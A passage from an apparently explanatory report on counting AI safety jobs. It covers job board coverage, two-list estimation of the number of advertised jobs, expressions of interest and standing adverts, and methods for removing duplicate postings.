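| Employer B | 10 | 4 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40% |

An employer could list all its jobs on the board but find most of its best candidates through referrals and other sites. Another could list only four of its jobs there and find half of the top candidates for those four through the board. The survey result would be the same for both.

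The survey covered only organisations that 80,000 Hours knew about, so it provides no evidence about employers its staff have never heard of. It also wasn't limited to AI. It is better evidence on whether the board is worth an employer's time, and the median organisation rated its satisfaction at 8 out of 10. The staff also learned of about 181 new placements made through the board. Their total for 2018 to 2025, which they expect is an underestimate, includes fellowships and volunteer positions.

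Researchers can estimate the share of vacancies that some commercial job boards list by comparing the boards with official vacancy surveys. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater, 2021) collects several of these estimates. CareerBuilder listed about 35 percent of vacancies in the United States, Reed listed 40 percent in Britain, and the largest Swedish board listed 95 percent in Sweden. These shares vary too widely to provide a typical rate to apply to AI safety jobs.

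### Estimating the total from two lists

Without an official survey, a researcher can estimate the number of advertised jobs from two overlapping lists. Statistical offices use the same method to check how many people a census missed. The formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of jobs on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose board A has 120 AI safety jobs, board B has 80, and 40 jobs are on both.

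1. Half of board B's jobs are also on board A (40 of 80).
2. If B's jobs are a fair sample of all advertised jobs, A has half of those as well.
3. Board A has 120 jobs, so the total is 240 (120 × 80 / 40).
4. The two boards have 160 different jobs between them (120 + 80 − 40), so another 80 are on neither.

Even if the method's assumptions are right, chance gives this estimate a margin of error of about 40 jobs either way.

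The second step is the weak one, because it assumes that being on one board doesn't affect a job's chance of being on the other. If board B's staff copy 20 more jobs from board A, B has 100 jobs and the overlap rises to 60. The formula then gives 200 (120 × 100 / 60), although employers are still advertising 240. The estimate will also be too low if both boards' staff check the same famous employers and overlook the same obscure ones. In AI safety this is more likely than copying, since 80,000 Hours and AI Safety Careers both take jobs from employers' own pages.

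Boards with different specialities cause the opposite error. In the next example, employers again advertise 240 jobs, but board A specialises in technical jobs and board B in policy jobs.

| | Jobs advertised | On board A | On board B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 160 | 100 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Policy | 80 | 20 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| All jobs together | 240 | 120 | 80 | 26 | 369 |

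Each board lists few of the jobs the other specialises in, so the overlap is small, and applying the formula to all the jobs together gives an estimate more than 50 percent too high. Estimating technical and policy jobs separately and adding the results gives the right answer. Copying is harder to correct because the researcher would need a list from a different kind of source, such as a survey asking employers what they are advertising.

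If a job is listed as "Research Engineer" on one board and "Member of Technical Staff" on the other, the researcher may not notice that it is on both. A missed match makes m too small and the estimated total too large.

Beręsewicz and colleagues faced most of these problems in Poland, where they used a register of jobs that employers had reported to public employment offices and a commercial job board, Pracuj.pl, which charges for adverts. They treated the two lists as negatively dependent, meaning that employers on one were less likely to be on the other. The simple formula would therefore have given too high a total, so they extended the method to allow for this and tested the extended version in simulations. They counted employers with at least one vacancy instead of individual jobs, which let them match the lists by company identification number. They concluded that Poland's official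 vacancy survey underestimated the number of such employers by about 10 to 15 percent, mainly because some employers didn't respond and others reported too few vacancies.

Counting employers would be a sensible way to start in AI safety as well. The two lists could be the 540 organisations in the 80,000 Hours dataset and the 108 in McAleese's 2025 tables. If all 108 were among the 540, the formula would give a total of 540. If only half were, it would give 1,080 (540 × 108 / 54), which would probably be too high because employers that the board lists only for career capital could not appear in McAleese's tables. The researcher should remove those employers before comparing the lists.

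Every version of the formula estimates only advertised jobs, however good the two lists are. If employers in the first example filled another 60 jobs by referral without advertising them, the true number would be 300, but the estimate would still be 240.

### Two comparisons with the 80,000 Hours board

No known study has systematically compared AI safety employers' adverts with the 80,000 Hours job board, but Animal Advocacy Careers made this comparison for animal advocacy jobs. It searched the websites of 27 nonprofits in late January 2020 and again in late March. Fifteen had openings, and the searches found 110 roles, or 82 without duplicates. Animal Advocacy Careers found "surprisingly few" of these roles on the 80,000 Hours board.

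Only one organisation, Charity Entrepreneurship, had all its paid jobs on the board. Several others had only some of theirs there, so the gaps can't all be because the board's staff hadn't heard of the employer. The staff may have rejected the missing jobs, or may not have checked the employers' pages at the right time.

The comparison also found that Animal Equality and Mercy For Animals had jobs on the 80,000 Hours board that their own websites did not show publicly. A count from hiring pages can therefore miss jobs that a curated board includes, so the best list would combine both.

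The board's coverage of AI jobs was probably better even then, because AI was one of the problems its staff spent most of their time on. The study is also more than six years old. Animal advocacy later got a specialist board, and Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) estimated a chance of about 60 percent that it would at least double the resources it spent on that board within 18 months. A decision like that by one organisation can quickly change a small board's coverage.

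The other comparison, of technical jobs, uses *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, which lists 115 jobs found by 26 April 2022. A job qualified if it was on the 80,000 Hours board or if its employer was on a separate list of organisations connected with effective altruism. The list of jobs can't fairly test the board's coverage, because these rules admitted any job on the board but excluded many that the board lacked.

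The list left out AI research jobs and internships. It also missed the startup Manifold Markets, whose co-founder replied that it was hiring. The author noted that some organisations were recruiting at conferences for jobs they had not yet posted.

The list marks which jobs were on the 80,000 Hours board only for OpenAI. The author added the marks after readers argued that some work at the company could do harm. Only two of the first 11 jobs were on the board, but the board's staff probably rejected most of the other nine, such as an engineering job on OpenAI's "monetization platform", rather than failing to find them. The board had every suitable job if only the two research engineering jobs belonged on it, or two out of three if the vacancy for a head of trust and safety operations belonged there too.

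## Repeated postings, standing adverts and postings for several hires

Even a complete collection of adverts would not give the number of jobs, because one job can have several postings, and one posting can cover several jobs or none. The table shows how each kind of mismatch affects two counts. The first is the number of live postings on one day, compared with the number of openings that day. The second is the number of new postings in a year, compared with the number of jobs employers tried to fill that year.

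| Mismatch | Live postings on one day | New postings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One job advertised on several boards or once per city | Too high | Too high |
| The same job posted again after a failed search | About right | Too high |
| A standing advert that never closes | Too low if several positions are open, too high if hiring has paused | Usually too low |
| An expression of interest | Too high | Too high |
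| One advert for several hires | Too low | Too low |

One advert can have several of these problems. In 2026 the job boards of two investment firms, Accel and Index Ventures, both carried Anthropic's advert for its fellows programme, so one advert became two postings. But the advert was for a cohort of fellows starting in July, and Anthropic accepts applications for later cohorts on a rolling basis, so even a count of two jobs is probably too low.

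The number of cities in an advert may not match the number of jobs. Jobvite's *Multiple Openings per Requisition*, a help page for recruitment software, explains that an employer may list several locations to hire one person who could work in any of them.

### Standing adverts

Recruiters call an advert that stays up indefinitely "evergreen". According to Ashby's *Evergreen Jobs/Postings*, an employer may use one because, for example, it always needs more people in a role, or wants to collect general applications and choose a team for each candidate later.

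One evergreen advert can lead to many hires. The software company GitLab uses one when it has at least three openings for the same job every quarter, or at least 12 a year, according to its *Talent Acquisition Process Framework for Creating REQs*. A count of new postings would include that advert only in the year it first appeared. GitLab hires each successful candidate into a separate, approved opening rather than the evergreen job, so its internal records show the number of positions even though the advert does not.

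Greenhouse recommends instead that the employer keep one job open and add a new opening to it after each hire. It measures the time to hire separately for each opening, but from the public advert alone this looks like a single job that takes years to fill. Some of the slowest roles in Hannay's figures on how long postings stay open may therefore be standing adverts.

### Expressions of interest

An expression of interest can look much like a job advert. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest* (2025), for advisers, gives preferred locations and a salary of more than £70,000 for someone with five years of highly relevant experience. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Work with us* listed no open positions but still invited expressions of interest. In another hiring round, the organisation had eight open positions and three expressions of interest, so counting all 11 would have overstated its openings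 by 38 percent.

An expression of interest can also lead to a second posting for the same job. In its *Expression of interest* for writer-researchers, 80,000 Hours promises to invite everyone who responds to apply if it later opens a formal hiring round. A job board that listed both notices would have two postings for one round.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which is not an AI safety organisation, has published the best data on what happens to these applicants. It analysed 12 of the 34 roles in its recruitment records, all from between January 2021 and April 2022:

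| | Full hiring rounds | Expressions of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 7 | 5 |
| Average applications per role | 54 | 53 |
| Applicants who reached the first stage | 48% | 21% |
| Hires | 7 | 0 |

The two kinds of posting therefore can't be told apart by the number of applicants. The seven full rounds led to seven hires only because one round produced two and another none. Including the expressions of interest, the Centre had 12 postings and seven hires.

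The zero covers only people hired for the role they had applied for, which is all the Centre recorded. In the comments, a staff member said that when the Centre opened a full hiring round for a product manager, it contacted everyone who had expressed interest in that role and moved those who were still interested into the round. He added that the Centre sometimes hires exceptional candidates straight from an expression of interest, and that including the expression-of-interest roles in the analysis had been more confusing than helpful.

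*Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023) reviewed by hand the 110 AI safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours board in May 2023. Of the 40 operations listings, nine were general applications that did not seem to be for an actual position, and eight were really information security jobs. Of the 72 research and engineering listings, six were expressions of interest.

| | As listed | Corrected |
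|---|---|---|
| Research and software engineering | 72 | 66 |
| Operations | 40 | 23 |
| All roles | 110 | 95 |

The eight security jobs stay in the overall total because they were real jobs in the wrong category. Operations' share of all roles falls by a third, from 36 to 24 percent, while the total falls by 14 percent. The corrected figures assume that no listing was removed twice. Some listings were in more than one category, so the true total could be as high as 101. It could also be below 95, because the author did not report checking the policy listings.

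### How far the 3,654 postings could be from the number of jobs

The researcher who analysed the 80,000 Hours dataset left expressions of interest in it, believing there were very few. The researcher also acknowledged that some roles might have been posted twice for one hire and others once for several. They could not check how often this happened, but thought it unlikely to make a significant difference.

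The hand count suggests that expressions of interest were not rare, at least in May 2023, which is within the period the dataset covers. But because the count was a snapshot, it over-represents adverts that stay up for a long time. If the 15 listings without a specific job stayed up three times as long as the other 95, they would have made up only about 5 percent of new postings (5 out of 100), rather than 14 percent.

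A simple formula gives a range for the number of jobs:

jobs = postings × (1 − *e* − *r*) × (1 + 2*m*)

*e* is the share of postings with no specific job, *r* is the share that repeat another posting, and *m* is the share of the remaining adverts that cover three jobs instead of one. The 5 and 14 percent values of *e* are based on the hand count. The other values are guesses.

| Case | *e* | *r* | *m* | Jobs | Difference from 3,654 |
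|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches are rare | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3,653 | 0% |
| All three are moderately common | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3,617 | −1% |
| Mostly over-counting | 14% | 10% | 0% | 2,777 | −24% |
| Mostly under-counting | 2% | 2% | 10% | 4,209 | +15% |

The researcher's total could be right even if mismatches are fairly common, because the errors may partly cancel out. But nobody has shown that they do, and a range of about 2,800 to 4,200 jobs is too wide to ignore.

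The finding that postings grew is more reliable. Monthly AI postings rose from 83 to 115 after June 2024. If jobs had not grown, 28 percent of the later postings would have to be repeats or expressions of interest, even if none of the earlier ones were. That share is higher than in the table's worst case.

The mix of roles would change slightly. If the hand count's rates applied to the whole dataset, the share of postings with the operations tag would fall from 19 to 17 percent. That could put operations behind information security, but research would still be far ahead of both. Searching the dataset's titles for "expression of interest" and "general application" would quickly improve the guess for *e*.

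### A procedure for removing repeats

The following procedure keeps the original list and records each change, so that someone else can reverse it.

1. Normalise employers and titles. "UK AISI" and "AI Security Institute" become one employer, and "Sr." becomes "Senior". Copy any label such as "expression of interest" into a separate column before simplifying the title.
2. Match the descriptions. Delete the employer's standard text about itself, then compare the duties and required skills. Treat close matches as possible repeats, and have a person check them.
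3. Merge locations. If matching adverts are live at the same time and differ only in city, keep one and list all the cities.
4. Set a window for reposts. If a matching advert appears within, say, 60 days after the last one came down, count it as the same search.
5. Flag standing adverts and expressions of interest. Report them separately instead of deleting them. In Greenhouse feeds, look for a missing job number. An advert live for more than six months needs checking by hand.
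6. Record the number of positions wherever the advert gives one.

Lightcast, which supplied the job adverts for CSET's classifier, uses a simpler rule. It treats adverts with the same normalised title, company and location as one posting if they appear within 60 days of the first. An employer that posted the same advert every day for a year would have six postings. The rule removes about 80 percent of the adverts Lightcast collects, partly because the company gathers them from many sites.

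The choice of window can change a count. When Lightcast switched to 60 days, its all-time total fell by 15 percent for New Zealand and 5 percent for Australia, but rose by 2 percent for Britain. A series that changes its window partway through could show growth or decline that never happened. Step 4 starts the window when an advert comes down, because a window that starts the day the advert goes up can expire during a long search. Any window will sometimes merge two separate jobs, for example if a nonprofit hires one research engineer in March and gets funding for another in April.

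The number of repeated postings also depends on how often a researcher searches for openings. For the animal advocacy comparison, *Effective Animal Advocacy Nonprofit Roles Spot-Check* (Harris, 2020) excluded 28 roles as duplicates because they appeared in both the January and March searches.

### When merging deletes a real job

This invented list has eight postings from two employers.

| No. | Employer and title | City | Source | Live |
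|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harrow AI, Research Engineer | London | Own site | 3 February to 20 March |
| 2 | Harrow AI Ltd, Research Eng. | London | Job board | 5 February to 20 March |
| 3 | Harrow AI, Research Engineer | New York | Own site | 3 February to 20 March |
| 4 | Harrow AI, Research Engineer | London | Own site | 10 April to 30 May |
| 5 | Harrow AI, Software Engineer | London | Own site | All year |
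| 6 | Fen Institute, Policy Analyst | Washington | Own site | 1 March to 15 April |
| 7 | Fen Institute, Policy Analyst | Brussels | Own site | 1 March to 15 April |
| 8 | Fen Institute, General Application | Remote | Own site | All year |

Steps 1 and 2 merge posting 2 into posting 1, leaving seven postings. Step 3 merges the New York advert into the London one and the Brussels advert into the Washington one, leaving five. Posting 4 appeared 21 days after posting 1 came down, so step 4 merges them, leaving four postings. Step 5 flags the software engineer advert as standing and the general application as an expression of interest. Two ordinary postings remain, one for a research engineer and one for a policy analyst.

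Harrow AI wanted one research engineer and hired three software engineers through its standing advert. The Fen Institute wanted two analysts, one to follow Congress and one to follow the European Union, and used the same description for both. That makes six jobs. The original count of eight is closer to this total than the cleaned count of two, or three with the standing advert. The procedure removes repeats but cannot add hires that an advert doesn't mention.

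Checking the job numbers in a Greenhouse feed could have prevented the mistake with the analysts. Two posts with the same job number are safe to merge, and posts with different numbers should stay separate unless there is other evidence that they are repeats. This rule can fail when an employer sets up a separate job in each city but hires only one person.

Similar adverts for different jobs are common. *Combining Embeddings and Domain Knowledge for Job Posting Duplicate Detection* (Engelbach, Klau and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants two Java developers for one project, one for the part users see and one for the systems behind it. A similar pair in AI safety is Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* and Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty*. Both adverts open with the same description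 of the company and are for the same finetuning team, but the first role covers values and character, while the second involves making models more truthful.

### How well software recognises repeats

Engelbach and colleagues tested several ways of detecting duplicate adverts for freelance IT projects. They used 74 pairs of real duplicates and 73 pairs that an early version of their software had wrongly flagged as duplicates. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and recall is the share of duplicate pairs that the method finds.

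| What the method compares | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping passages in the full text | 48% | 66% |
| Meaning of the titles | 49% | 74% |
| Skills, with more weight on rare ones | 84% | 97% |
| Average of three skill-based scores | 89% | 99% |

About half the test pairs were duplicates, so the first two methods were no more precise than guessing. The full texts of different adverts share too much standard wording, and unrelated employers use the same job titles. Comparing the listed skills works better because they are usually the most specific part of an advert. The results may look somewhat better than they should, since the researchers used the same pairs to set the thresholds and to test the methods.

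Over six months of real use, with stricter thresholds, their software reduced 58,860 adverts to about 43,700, a fall of 26 percent. That rate shouldn't be applied to the 80,000 Hours board, because its staff choose each listing and would probably notice many repeats.

Other studies have used simpler text matching. *Prompt Engineer* (2025) scored each pair of adverts by the words they share, with less weight on common words, and treated pairs scoring above 0.95 out of 1 as duplicates. It then grouped adverts linked by these matches and kept one from each group. This can merge too many adverts, because if advert A matches B and B matches C, all three become one posting even if A and C don't match.

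Software also misses repeats. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) looked for duplicates with three kinds of automatic matching, followed by a manual review that kept adverts for different vacancies if they only shared a recruiter's standard text. The people labelling the adverts still found another 39 duplicates, about 4 percent of the collection.

Missing information makes it harder to match duplicate adverts. Of the roughly 112,000 adverts from job websites used in *Multilingual De-Duplication Strategies* (2024), a quarter had no company name and about half had no location. Employers' own feeds largely avoid this problem, since the employer is known and the feed has a field for location.

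Engelbach and colleagues had to discard 29 of the original 176 pairs of adverts in their test because even recruitment experts could not confidently decide whether both adverts in each pair were for the same job.
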